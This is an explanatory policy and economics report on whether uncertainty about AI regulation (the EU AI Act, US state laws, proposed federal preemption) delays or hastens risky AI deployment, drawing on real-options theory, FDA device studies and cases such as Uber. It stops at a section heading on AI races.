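# Does regulatory ambiguity slow or speed risky AI deployment?

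## What regulatory ambiguity is, and which AI deployments count as risky

Regulatory ambiguity is uncertainty about whether a rule will be adopted, what it will require, how an existing rule applies to a particular product, or whether anyone will enforce it. Firms that build or use artificial intelligence often face all four kinds of uncertainty at once. They have to decide whether to deploy systems that sort job applications, score borrowers or assist surgeons, while the laws on such systems are new, unfinished or due to take effect on dates that legislators have already changed.

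There are three main views of how firms respond to regulatory ambiguity. The first is that ambiguity delays deployment, because a firm that waits avoids sinking money into a product that the eventual rule may forbid or make costly. The second is that ambiguity speeds up deployment, because a firm that launches before the rules settle gains customers, revenue, and perhaps better legal treatment. The third is that ambiguity mainly changes which firms deploy and how carefully they do it, so counting launches misses most of the effect.

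### The rules as of December 2026

The European Union has the most extensive AI law. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, bans a handful of practices and places detailed duties on high-risk systems. These are systems used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit, or as a safety part of a regulated product. Separate chapters cover transparency and general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate those models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

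The duties start in stages, and the stage that matters most to sellers of high-risk systems has been postponed. For the listed uses, it was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved it on 29 June, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), a guide by the law firm Freshfields. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. According to its preamble, legislators postponed the duties because the technical standards that firms need to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment bodies.

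The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but several states have written their own for the largest developers. The payments news site The Paypers summarised the main duties in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has a similar law and is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

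The EU dates in this table follow the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: first bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: transparency duties; enforcement against developers of general-purpose models |
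| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act; Illinois's SB 315 also starts at the beginning of the year |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2028 | Illinois: annual independent audits |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

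In late 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a task force to challenge "burdensome" state AI laws, have the administration review all such laws, and threaten to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration finds onerous (Vinals Musquera and Brennen, 2026, *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so these laws stand until a court or Congress removes them.

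In September 2026, Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord was voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

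### Four kinds of doubt

The clearest current example of doubt about whether a rule will come is in Congress. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators have a draft federal AI law that would override state ones. Until the draft passes or fails, a developer preparing for New York's law cannot know whether that law will still apply in a year.

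Even a firm certain that Congress will act would not know what the rule will say. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would suspend state AI laws for three years. The Senate draft three months later would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. A firm would prepare quite differently for each. The rules are also unsettled in the EU, where the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

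A third doubt concerns rules that have been enacted but whose wording leaves unclear how they apply. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy". In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) worked through what this could mean for an app that checks for melanoma, a skin cancer. One such app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. But melanoma is rare, so a program that labelled everyone healthy could score about as well. If two people in a thousand had the disease, it would be right 998 times and miss both patients. A developer has to choose which measure to use, how to balance missed cancers against false alarms, which patients to test on, and what score is good enough. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that settles what "appropriate" means.

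The EU's usual remedy is the harmonised standard, a technical document that firms can follow to be legally presumed compliant. The Commission requested a set for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management. The accuracy standard is still in development. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to select, measure and document a metric, but to leave the acceptable error rate to developers and, in the end, to enforcement agencies.

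Some regulatory ambiguity may be unavoidable. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators have to write in general terms to cover many products, and that developers, auditors and regulators can work out the practical meaning only by dealing with real systems. They consider ambiguity useful within reasonable bounds because it leaves room for that learning. Their argument is conceptual and offers no way to tell how much ambiguity is too much. Legislators judged the term "safety component" too ambiguous and rewrote its definition in the July amendment, because developers could not tell from the old wording whether their system was one.

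Developers have meanwhile been interpreting the Act for themselves. *Studying AI Act Mentions*, a November study by Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for references to the Act. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards (the description pages of models, datasets and demos), 1,394 mentioned it, or about one in 3,000. Two coders sorted these mentions by hand. Most (1,129) were short statements about compliance or responsibility, such as that a release complied or that the user was responsible for compliance. They usually didn't explain how the release complied.

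Nine cards claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner reasoned that a model was not general-purpose because its training had taken fewer than 10²³ calculations. The owner attributed that threshold to the Act, but it comes from a non-binding Commission guideline. In a discussion thread, the owners of the image generator Stable Diffusion said they had retired versions 2.0 and 2.1 partly to tidy up their range and partly to get ahead of the Act's 2026 requirements. These examples don't show how often developers wrongly reason that the Act exempts them or withdraw models early because of it. The search caught only pages that name the Act, many repositories may fall outside the Act, and firms tend to discuss legal questions in private.

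The fourth doubt, about enforcement, can remain even when the law's text is clear. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the EU unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff when its powers were about to begin. National regulators, who will police most high-risk systems, are further behind. By March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for market surveillance, a step due the previous August, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor on 6 August, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., 2026).

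Unlike other kinds of ambiguity, doubt about enforcement always lowers the expected penalty for breaking a rule, compared with certain enforcement, because a firm might escape inspection. A vague requirement, for example, may turn out either stricter or looser than the firm guessed.

### Risk and ambiguity

Economists use the word ambiguity more narrowly. They say a firm faces risk when it knows the odds and ambiguity when it does not. Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921, calling the second case "uncertainty", and Daniel Ellsberg turned it into a thought experiment in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single estimate of the mix can justify both preferences. Preferring the first urn for red implies that the second has fewer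 than 50 red balls, and preferring it for black implies that the second has fewer than 50 black balls, but the second urn holds 100 balls in total.

The distinction can determine whether a firm launches a product. Suppose a rule would cost the firm €10 million if it applied to the product. If the firm's lawyers estimate a 30% chance that it applies, the expected cost is €3 million, and a product that earns €4 million is worth launching. If they can say only that the chance is between 10% and 60%, the expected cost is between €1 million and €6 million, and whether the firm launches the same product depends on whether its managers plan for the worst case or the best.

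Lawyers and policy writers generally use "regulatory ambiguity" or "regulatory uncertainty" for both situations, and most studies measure neither cleanly, observing instead something that tends to accompany doubt. For example, Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite a finding that firms introducing the first medical device of a new kind spend about a third longer in US approval than the firms that follow. The delay shrinks when regulators issue objective guidance, which suggests that doubt is part of the cause. But a first device is also harder to assess, and researchers can't tell from the approval time what odds its maker had in mind.

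### Deployment, and when it is risky

Deployment means putting an AI system on sale or into real use. Research, fundraising and training come earlier and may never lead to deployment. A developer, which the AI Act calls a "provider", builds the system. A deployer uses it in its own business, for example, a bank that uses a credit-scoring model it has bought.

The usual indicators of innovation can move differently from deployment and from each other. Vinals Musquera and Brennen point out that research spending may reflect compliance costs, and that some firms responded to the EU's data protection law by moving from radical new products to incremental improvements. For example, a developer whose CV-sorting tool is nearly ready when a new rule appears may postpone the launch and spend the time on testing and paperwork, so research spending rises while launches fall. Employers may meanwhile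 buy more of the CV sorters already on the market, so adoption rises as well. A study of research spending, launches or adoption alone could measure that indicator correctly and still not show whether risky deployment had slowed or sped up.

A risky deployment is one with substantial expected harm to people other than the firm, such as users, bystanders or job applicants. Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone exposed. The legal category of high-risk systems is a first approximation. The list on the European Commission's *AI Act* page includes CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery and safety components in transport. But a carefully tested CV sorter may do little harm, while a general-purpose model that helps intruders break into computer systems may do a great deal without being on the list. The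 legal category can also change while the risk stays the same, as when the July amendment clarified that systems intended only for things like user assistance, convenience or performance optimisation are not safety components.

Total harm depends on the number of deployments and the average harm each one does, and ambiguity can push these in opposite directions. Suppose 100 firms each plan to launch one system, with an average expected harm of one unit. If ambiguity deters 20 firms and leads the other 80 to skimp on testing, raising their average expected harm to 1.5 units, total expected harm rises from 100 units to 120 despite the fewer launches.

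### Compared with what?

Whether ambiguity slows deployment depends on what firms would have faced instead. Suppose the alternative for the CV sorter is a clear, strict rule, such as an independent audit before sale. Ambiguity then probably brings more launches, because some firms will gamble on never needing the audit. If the alternative is a clear and lax rule, say a one-line notice to applicants, ambiguity probably brings fewer, because the firm has to allow for something worse. With no AI rule as the alternative, the direction is open: a possible future rule is a cost, and it is also a reason to get in first. (Even then, discrimination and consumer law would still apply.)

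Public debate tends to mix these comparisons. Trump's order is based on the claim that state rules hold back American firms, which compares having more rules with having fewer. Vinals Musquera and Brennen reply that uncertainty disrupts innovation far more than regulation does, which compares unclear rules with clear ones. Both claims could be true. The reply is also about innovation, so a clear rule that stops a harmful product counts as a loss, even though it protects the people the product would have harmed.

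Real changes in the law seldom alter only one thing. The July 2026 amendment gave sellers of high-risk systems a later date and a narrower definition of "safety component", but left the accuracy requirement as vague as before. If launches of such systems rise in 2027, the delay, the new definition and the vague accuracy requirement could each be a cause, and comparing the number of launches before and after the amendment won't show which.

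## The case that ambiguity makes firms wait

A firm that does not know what a rule will require can often find out by waiting. It gives up some early revenue but can still drop the plan at no cost. Economists call the gain from keeping that choice open the option value of waiting.

Ben Bernanke used the idea to explain booms and slumps in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). The working-paper version, Bernanke (1980), gives the example of an energy-importing country after its suppliers form a cartel. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which pay best if it lasts. Either kind is certain to earn something, and idle money earns nothing. Investors may still build neither until they know more about whether the cartel will survive, because they cannot convert one kind of machine into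 the other.

Other economists then estimated how large the effect could be. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) found in simulations that, on reasonable assumptions, a firm may do best to wait until a project's benefits are about twice its cost. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) concluded that for governments that want more investment, stable and credible policy may matter more than tax incentives or interest rates. A 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the argument standard.

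### A hiring tool and an unsettled rule

Suppose a developer can launch an AI hiring tool for €10 million. In a year it will learn whether the rule for such tools is lenient or strict, and the two are equally likely. The tool will then be worth €16 million under the lenient rule and €6 million under the strict one. If the developer launches now, it also earns €1 million in the first year. The discount rate is 10%, so the developer divides anything it will receive a year from now by 1.1.

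If the developer launches now, it earns 1, pays 10 and owns a tool whose average value in a year is 11:

1 + 11/1.1 − 10 = 1

If it waits, it launches only under the lenient rule, for a gain of 16 − 10 = 6, and otherwise spends nothing:

0.5 × 6/1.1 = 2.73

So the developer waits, even though launching now would be profitable. Pindyck gives an example with the same structure, in which a widget factory is worth $300 if the firm builds it at once and $386 if the firm first waits a year to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. A firm that invests gives up the option of waiting, and Pindyck argues that it should count the value of that option as part of the cost. For the hiring tool, the full cost of launching now is 10 + 2.73 = 12.73, which is more than the 11 the launch brings in.

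If the rule turns out to be lenient, a developer that waits launches the tool a year late. If it turns out to be strict, that developer never launches, whereas one that had already launched would keep selling the tool, because the 10 is already spent and the tool is still worth 6. Waiting then prevents harm if legislators made the rule strict because such tools turn away qualified applicants, but it only loses the tool's benefits if they misjudged a harmless tool.

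### When waiting pays

Bernanke's rule is to invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the investment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. For the hiring tool, a year's delay loses 1 in revenue but saves a year's interest on the launch cost, worth 0.91 today, so the net cost of delay is 0.09. A mistake has a probability of one half and a size of 10 − 6 = 4, or 3.64 in today's money, so the expected loss from a mistake is 1.82. Waiting beats launching by the difference between 1.82 and 0.09, which is 1.73.

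The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Launch now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.73 |
| Tool worth 26, not 16, under the lenient rule | 5.55 | 7.27 |
| Tool worth 2, not 6, under the strict rule | −0.82 | 2.73 |
| Developer learns nothing during the year | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Developer recovers all 10 if the rule is strict | 2.82 | 2.73 |
| Developer owes 2 in compensation if it launched and the rule is strict | 0.09 | 2.73 |

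Making the lenient outcome better raises the value of both choices equally, so the gap stays at 1.73, but making the strict outcome worse widens it. In this model, a government that hints at a near-ban therefore slows launches, while hinting at an even more generous rule does not speed them up.

If legislators aim their strictest rules at the most harmful systems, ambiguity should delay risky deployments more than safe ones. An unsettled hiring law, for example, gives the developer of a CV sorter a reason to wait and the developer of a spelling checker almost none. This difference is probably the best reason to think that ambiguity can protect the public. It depends on firms expecting the most harmful systems to face the strictest rules, which is less likely when the law's categories fit the real risks badly.

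Waiting also helps only if the firm will learn something. According to Bernanke, uncertainty that is unlikely to shrink soon does not affect the decision, and in the table a developer who expects no news launches at once. A developer can expect to learn fairly soon whether Congress passes the Senate's draft AI law. It may have to wait much longer to learn what the AI Act means by "an appropriate level of accuracy", because a regulator or court may settle that only in a dispute over a system already in use. If every developer waited for such a ruling, none would get it. Bernanke also allows that uncertainty can be a reason to invest where firms learn by investing.

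### How much of an AI launch is irreversible

The case for waiting rests on the launch cost being lost. If the developer could recover all 10 when the rule proved strict, launching now would be worth

1 + (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 10)/1.1 − 10 = 2.82

and would narrowly beat waiting. The developer would have to recover at least 9.8 of the 10 to prefer launching, so even a small permanent loss is enough to make it wait. That threshold is high because a year's delay costs so little in this example. If the tool earned 2 in its first year instead of 1, recovering 7.6 would be enough.

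An AI launch can be hard to reverse even when the software is easy to switch off. A developer that runs a CV sorter on rented servers can shut it down in an afternoon and stop paying for the computing, but the server bill may be a small part of what the launch cost. Pindyck counts most marketing and advertising spending as lost once a firm has paid for it, along with much of the cost of hiring and training staff. A firm that owns its computers will usually get much less than it paid if it sells them. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

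An employer that uses the CV sorter may have more to lose than its developer. The employer has to connect the tool to its applicant records, retrain recruiters and redesign how they shortlist candidates. If a strict rule then forces it to stop using the tool, it must also pay to undo much of this work.

Liability can make the loss larger than the launch cost. Even if the firm withdraws the tool, some applicants the tool has already rejected may have claims under discrimination law. In the last row of the table, a compensation bill of 2 eliminates nearly all the profit from launching now. Damage to the firm's reputation has much the same effect but is harder to estimate.

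The waiting view therefore predicts longer delays for some AI products than for others. A company that adds a chatbot to an existing website, on rented servers and with little at stake for users, has hardly any reason to wait, while a hospital that rebuilds its operating theatres around a surgical robot has a strong one.

### Pilots before full deployment

Firms can also try a system out on a small scale. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a theoretical paper from September, compares three choices for a company that might adopt AI. The company can deploy now, which earns money immediately but ties it to today's technology. It can wait to see how good AI becomes. Or it can first run a pilot, which costs something and earns nothing directly but teaches the company how to use AI well, and then decide.

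Greater uncertainty makes waiting and piloting more valuable, because the company can still decline to deploy if things turn out badly. It does not change the value of deploying now. A pilot beats waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. In one of Tewari's numerical examples, the company expects AI to be 1.8 times as good in the next period. If a system installed today would capture only a fifth of that improvement, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If it would capture four-fifths, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice.

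Tewari chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from real companies. The model covers uncertainty about technical progress and does not include a regulator. Tewari is affiliated with Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and enterprise software, and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

The same reasoning applies to rules if a firm can learn something from a pilot that stays useful whichever rule is adopted. Suppose the developer of the hiring tool can spend 0.5 on a pilot that adds 2 to the tool's later value under either rule. The pilot is worth 0.5 × 8/1.1 − 0.5 = 3.14, compared with 2.73 for waiting. Under the strict rule, the tool would be worth 8, still less than the launch cost, so the developer would drop it.

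Ambiguity could reduce full launches while increasing the number of small trials on real people, so it may not keep risky systems away from the public. A developer can test a hiring tool on old applications, whose outcomes it already knows, without exposing anyone to the tool's mistakes. But if it pilots the tool on live vacancies, it has deployed it, and the applicants the tool wrongly rejects lose as much as they would after a full launch.

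### The argument applied to AI policy

In their April 2026 Brookings Institution article, Vinals Musquera and Brennen use this reasoning against President Trump's order on state AI laws. They argue that unpredictable rules make projects look riskier to firms, raise the cost of financing them and discourage new entrants, especially small ones. Large firms have lawyers and reserves and can change course more easily. In their view, an order meant to free AI companies from burdensome laws may disrupt innovation by leaving firms unsure which laws will survive.

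The evidence they cite comes from many fields. In nanomedicine, unclear rules slowed the move from scientific discovery to technical application. Other studies link regulatory uncertainty to lower research investment and less patenting. Hardly any of this evidence concerns AI, and most of it measures innovation or investment, not deployment. One of the studies is about uncertain monetary policy, which can make borrowing harder but doesn't make it unclear whether a product is legal.

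Vinals Musquera and Brennen also report that some firms respond to uncertainty by taking part in policymaking or keeping their plans flexible. Their conclusion that uncertainty "consistently undermines, or at minimum, delays innovation" is stronger than this mixed evidence supports.

The mixed results may partly reflect different kinds of uncertainty. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation in the United States* (2011), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, notes that uncertainty about a future regulation can lead firms to innovate because they start preparing for it, even if it is never adopted. These firms may still postpone their launches.

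### Delay where approval comes first

The best evidence that ambiguity causes delay comes from the medical device research that Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, studied 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and stents, that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from applications filed between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow groups called product codes, and the sample covered 249 of them. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first rival submitted after that device won approval. The first device took 34% (7.2 months) longer to win approval, after adjusting for differences in the company, its experience with the FDA, the medical specialty, the year and access to faster review.

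Stern tested whether unfamiliar technology explained the delay by looking at heart devices, where the FDA sometimes gives a familiar technology a new code after a design change. Some devices were therefore first in their code even though reviewers already knew how they worked, and these still took longer. After Stern controlled for whether a device was first in its code, being the first of its technological type made no detectable difference.

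The FDA's guidance documents provided a second test. Manufacturers first submitted drug-eluting stents, which hold an artery open and release medication, to the FDA in 2002, but the agency did not publish formal criteria for judging them until 2008. Stern examined four such documents, which covered nine product codes, and matched the affected devices with similar ones that had no new guidance. Approval took about 6.1 months less after publication, a 41% reduction. But only 15 of the 64 devices in the affected codes came after the guidance, and the FDA chose which devices to write it for. If it chose devices it was already learning to review quickly, the estimate is too high.

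The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), puts the cost of a 7.2-month delay at more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. This gives companies a reason to let someone else go first, because the pioneer pays to find out what the FDA requires and its rivals benefit from what it learns.

There is some sign that companies act on this. In heart devices, small independent companies made up a smaller share of pioneers (7% to 17%, depending on the definition) than of followers (14% to 23%), although Stern's statistical evidence for the difference is weak. The main results measure how long the FDA took to approve devices, not whether companies chose to wait. The sample also leaves out devices that companies abandoned before approval, so the study cannot show how many products ambiguity stopped altogether.

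The findings apply most directly to AI systems that need outside approval before sale, such as diagnostic software or surgical robots. Ambiguity delays deployment of these systems even if the developer is eager to launch. By contrast, the AI Act will let developers of CV sorters assess their own systems, so they can launch while the meaning of the rules is still in doubt.

### German power companies that did not wait

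Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that German power companies did not necessarily postpone investment when they were unsure how the EU's carbon trading scheme would develop. Their case study covered 80% of the country's power generation industry. Yet the theory that ambiguity makes firms wait should apply especially well to power plants, because they are expensive, last for decades and have few other uses.

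The researchers identified three reasons why companies invested. Companies wanted resources that would give them a competitive advantage, and those that expected to gain by moving before their rivals tended to invest sooner. Some investments made a company's other resources more valuable. The need to meet social expectations also drove some of the investment, according to *Uncertain climate regulations* (2009), a summary of the study supplied by its publisher, Wiley.

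An AI developer could have similar reasons to launch. Releasing a hiring tool early might win large employers as customers before a rival does, or help the developer sell its existing payroll software. Investors may also expect every software company to have an AI product.

Option theory can accommodate all these reasons, because each one increases what a firm loses by waiting. If launching the hiring tool now brought benefits worth more than 2.73 in the first year, instead of 1, the developer would stop waiting. Hoffmann and colleagues show that such benefits can be large enough to matter even in an industry where mistakes are hard to undo. A case study of one industry can't show how often this happens, and they do not claim that uncertainty never delays investment. But their finding means that nobody can infer delay from ambiguity and irreversibility without also knowing what a firm loses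 by waiting.

### Why firms ask for clear rules

Firms often say that they want clarity, but this does not prove that ambiguity holds them back, and option value alone does not explain the demand. Suppose legislators replaced the doubt about the hiring tool with a clear rule under which the tool would be worth 11 for certain, the average of 16 and 6. The developer would launch at once instead of waiting, and make 1. It would be worse off than under the unsettled rule, which was worth 2.73 to it because it could wait and launch only after good news.

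The legal scholars Baker and Raskolnikov offer a different explanation in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*. They assume that regulators pursue the worst violations first, or punish them more heavily. A firm that falls far short of the law then faces a larger expected penalty than one that narrowly misses, but a firm that far exceeds the law gets no reward. Suppose a developer tests its CV sorter on 500 past applications. If the law clearly requires 600, the shortfall is 100. If the law is vague and equally likely to require 400 or 800, the average requirement is still 600, but the shortfall is either zero or 300, which averages 150. The vaguer law therefore raises the developer's expected penalty for the same amount of testing.

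A firm may therefore accept a clear rule that is somewhat stricter than what it expected on average. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three-quarters said they would pay higher taxes in return for more clarity about acceptable tax planning. The question was hypothetical and about tax, and businesses might be less willing if they actually had to pay more.

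Other kinds of doubt have no such effect in the model. If a firm knows the average chance of an inspection and the average fine, it doesn't care whether the true figures might be somewhat higher or lower, because the possibilities cancel out. A government that wanted firms to feel more secure would therefore do better to clarify what the law requires than to announce how many inspections it plans. The model describes how well off firms are and doesn't include a choice of launch date. Lower expected profits might lead a firm to drop a marginal product, but they don't give it a reason to wait unless it also expects to learn more.

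The result reverses when a firm needs approval from a cautious regulator who accepts only proposals that comfortably exceed the legal standard. The firm is then no worse off if the standard turns out to be extremely strict than if it is just strict, since the regulator refuses either way, and it gains if the standard turns out to be very lax. On that reasoning, makers of medical devices should welcome vague standards. But Baker and Raskolnikov leave out the time that approval takes, which Stern measured, so a company could benefit from a vague standard and still lose months finding out what the regulator wants.

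## The case that ambiguity makes firms launch early

In the hiring-tool example, the developer waits because launching early would gain it only an extra first year's revenue of €1 million. Many firms stand to gain more. An early launch may exempt a product from the new rule, stop a rival from taking the market, change the rule itself, or earn profits long before any penalty arrives. Each mechanism works only under certain conditions, and not all of them depend on ambiguity.

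### Getting in before the cut-off

Legislators sometimes exempt products that are already on the market when a new rule starts, a practice often called grandfathering. Suppose a hiring tool launched now would escape the strict rule with probability g. An exempt tool stays worth 16 instead of falling to 6. The strict rule has a one-half chance of arriving, so the hope of exemption adds 0.5 × 10g/1.1 to the value of launching now, which becomes

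1 + 4.55g

Waiting is still worth 2.73, so the developer launches at once if g exceeds about 38%.

An exemption also changes how the developer responds to the threat of a strict rule.

| Chance of the strict rule | Launch now, no exemption | Launch now, certain exemption | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.73 | 5.55 | 4.36 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.55 | 2.73 |
| 80% | −1.73 | 5.55 | 1.09 |
| 100% | −3.55 | 5.55 | 0 |

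Raising the chance of a strict rule from 50% to 80% gives a developer that can't get an exemption more reason to wait. But for a developer that is certain of exemption, it increases the advantage of launching over waiting from 2.8 to 4.5. Politicians who threaten a strict rule while promising to exempt existing products therefore give developers a reason to launch early.

The advantage of launching early is largest when the strict rule is certain to come, so doubt about whether it will come weakens the rush to launch. But doubt about the cut-off date may strengthen it, because a developer that knows the date can keep testing until shortly before it, while one that doesn't has to launch sooner to be sure of meeting it.

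The exemption also has to last. Developers update software often, and if a major update ended the exemption, the tool would lose much of its extra value. Legislators can prevent the rush by exempting only products launched before they announced the rule.

Landowners face a similar incentive. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 lets federal agencies limit or prohibit building that may destroy the habitat of a threatened species. An owner who fears such a restriction may build first. *Land development restrictions and preemptive action* analyses this response. The owner doesn't need an exemption clause, because once the habitat is gone there is nothing left to protect. Most AI products are easier to stop, so their developers depend on what legislators decide. A model that anyone can download is more like the cleared land, because neither the regulator nor the developer can recall the copies.

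### A rival that does not wait

Suppose a rival takes the whole market with probability p if the developer waits. Waiting is then worth (1 − p) × 2.73 and launching now is still worth 1, so launching now is better once p exceeds about 63%.

A smaller loss is enough to remove the advantage of waiting if that loss is certain. If waiting would reduce the tool's value by 24%, the tool would be worth about 12.2 under the lenient rule instead of 16. After the launch cost of 10, the developer would gain only about 2.2, so waiting would be worth no more than launching now.

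This mechanism works only if an early lead lasts. Employers that have connected one company's CV sorter to their applicant records may be slow to replace it, whereas someone using a chatbot can switch in a minute. The mechanism also requires a rival willing to launch under the same unsettled rule. Two identical developers would each make 2.73 if both waited, but either would make only 1 by launching alone, so both would wait if each trusted the other to wait. A rival may launch anyway if it is more optimistic about the rule or has less to lose.

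Even a rival that is breaking the law can force a firm to respond. Edelman points out in *When Your Competitors Ignore the Law* that a taxi owner losing passengers to such a company gets little help from the hope that regulators will eventually penalise it.

### Products too popular to ban

A launch can also change the rule. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) defines its title term as going into a business whose plan depends largely on changing the law. Its main example is Uber. Many cities limited the number of licensed taxis, and Uber's legality was questionable at best. It launched anyway, reportedly ignored an order to stop in San Francisco, and sometimes subsidized fares to attract passengers.

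Uber mobilized those passengers against regulators. When Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, the company sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber drivers, and several weeks later officials granted a temporary permit. In New York, Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app to show the 25-minute wait it predicted if Mayor de Blasio's proposed limits passed. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan.

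In the hiring example, influence over the rule would be enough to justify an early launch if launching cut the chance of a strict rule from 50% to below 31%. But a lenient rule also helps developers that did not try to influence it. At 31%, launching now is worth 2.73 to the developer that influenced the rule, while a rival that waited has an option worth 3.76, so each developer would prefer that the other launch early.

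Barry and Pollman identify several conditions that favour the strategy. The company needs users it can add cheaply, contact directly and persuade to act, and it helps if some of them are affluent. State and local laws are easier to change than national ones, and elected politicians respond to users more than judges do. Fines deter companies less than the threat of prison does. In some US states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and mobile payment companies have been less willing to test the limits of the law there.

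Napster, a music-sharing service, went bankrupt despite its popularity after losing a copyright case in federal court. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, went bankrupt after losing in the Supreme Court. Barry and Pollman chose prominent companies to illustrate their theory, so their cases can't show how often the strategy works. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter followed Uber through cities, state legislatures and courts, and also concluded that existing models of regulation did not fit its case.

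A popular chatbot meets most of these conditions, but a CV sorter does not, because its customers are employers and the applicants it rejects have no reason to defend it. A company also can't challenge the EU's AI Act one city at a time, as Uber did with taxi rules.

Influence doesn't always make the public worse off, because an old rule may protect existing businesses at customers' expense, and a launch shows people what the rule has kept from them. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that breaking the law in this way can create overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. The argument is weaker for products that harm people other than their users. Uber's passengers could judge the service for themselves, but a job applicant may never learn that a program rejected them.

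### Gains now, penalties later

A firm may also launch because it expects any penalty to be unlikely or late. Suppose the developer loses 10 under the strict rule only if regulators enforce it against the tool. Then launching now is better than waiting if the chance of enforcement is below about 62%.

Weak enforcement creates a different incentive from an exemption, although this result looks like the exemption result in reverse. An exemption rewards only developers that launch early, whereas a developer that launches late can also escape a weak regulator. If enforcement is less than 60% likely, the developer would launch even after a strict rule arrived. Nothing it could learn during the year would change its decision, so it has no reason to wait, but it gains only 0.09 by launching now.

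Late penalties work in much the same way. At a 10% discount rate, a loss of 10 that arrives five years after the rule starts counts as a loss of about 6.2 at the start, which is roughly the size of loss at which the developer stops waiting.

Start-ups may give penalties even less weight, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Barry and Pollman quote Yishan Wong, an investor and former chief executive of Reddit, who reasoned that for minor violations a start-up's officers risk little beyond the company being sued out of existence. An established company, by contrast, has a profitable business to protect. A company can also treat fines as an ordinary business cost, as Uber did for a time when it paid its drivers' fines in Paris.

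### Models of AI races

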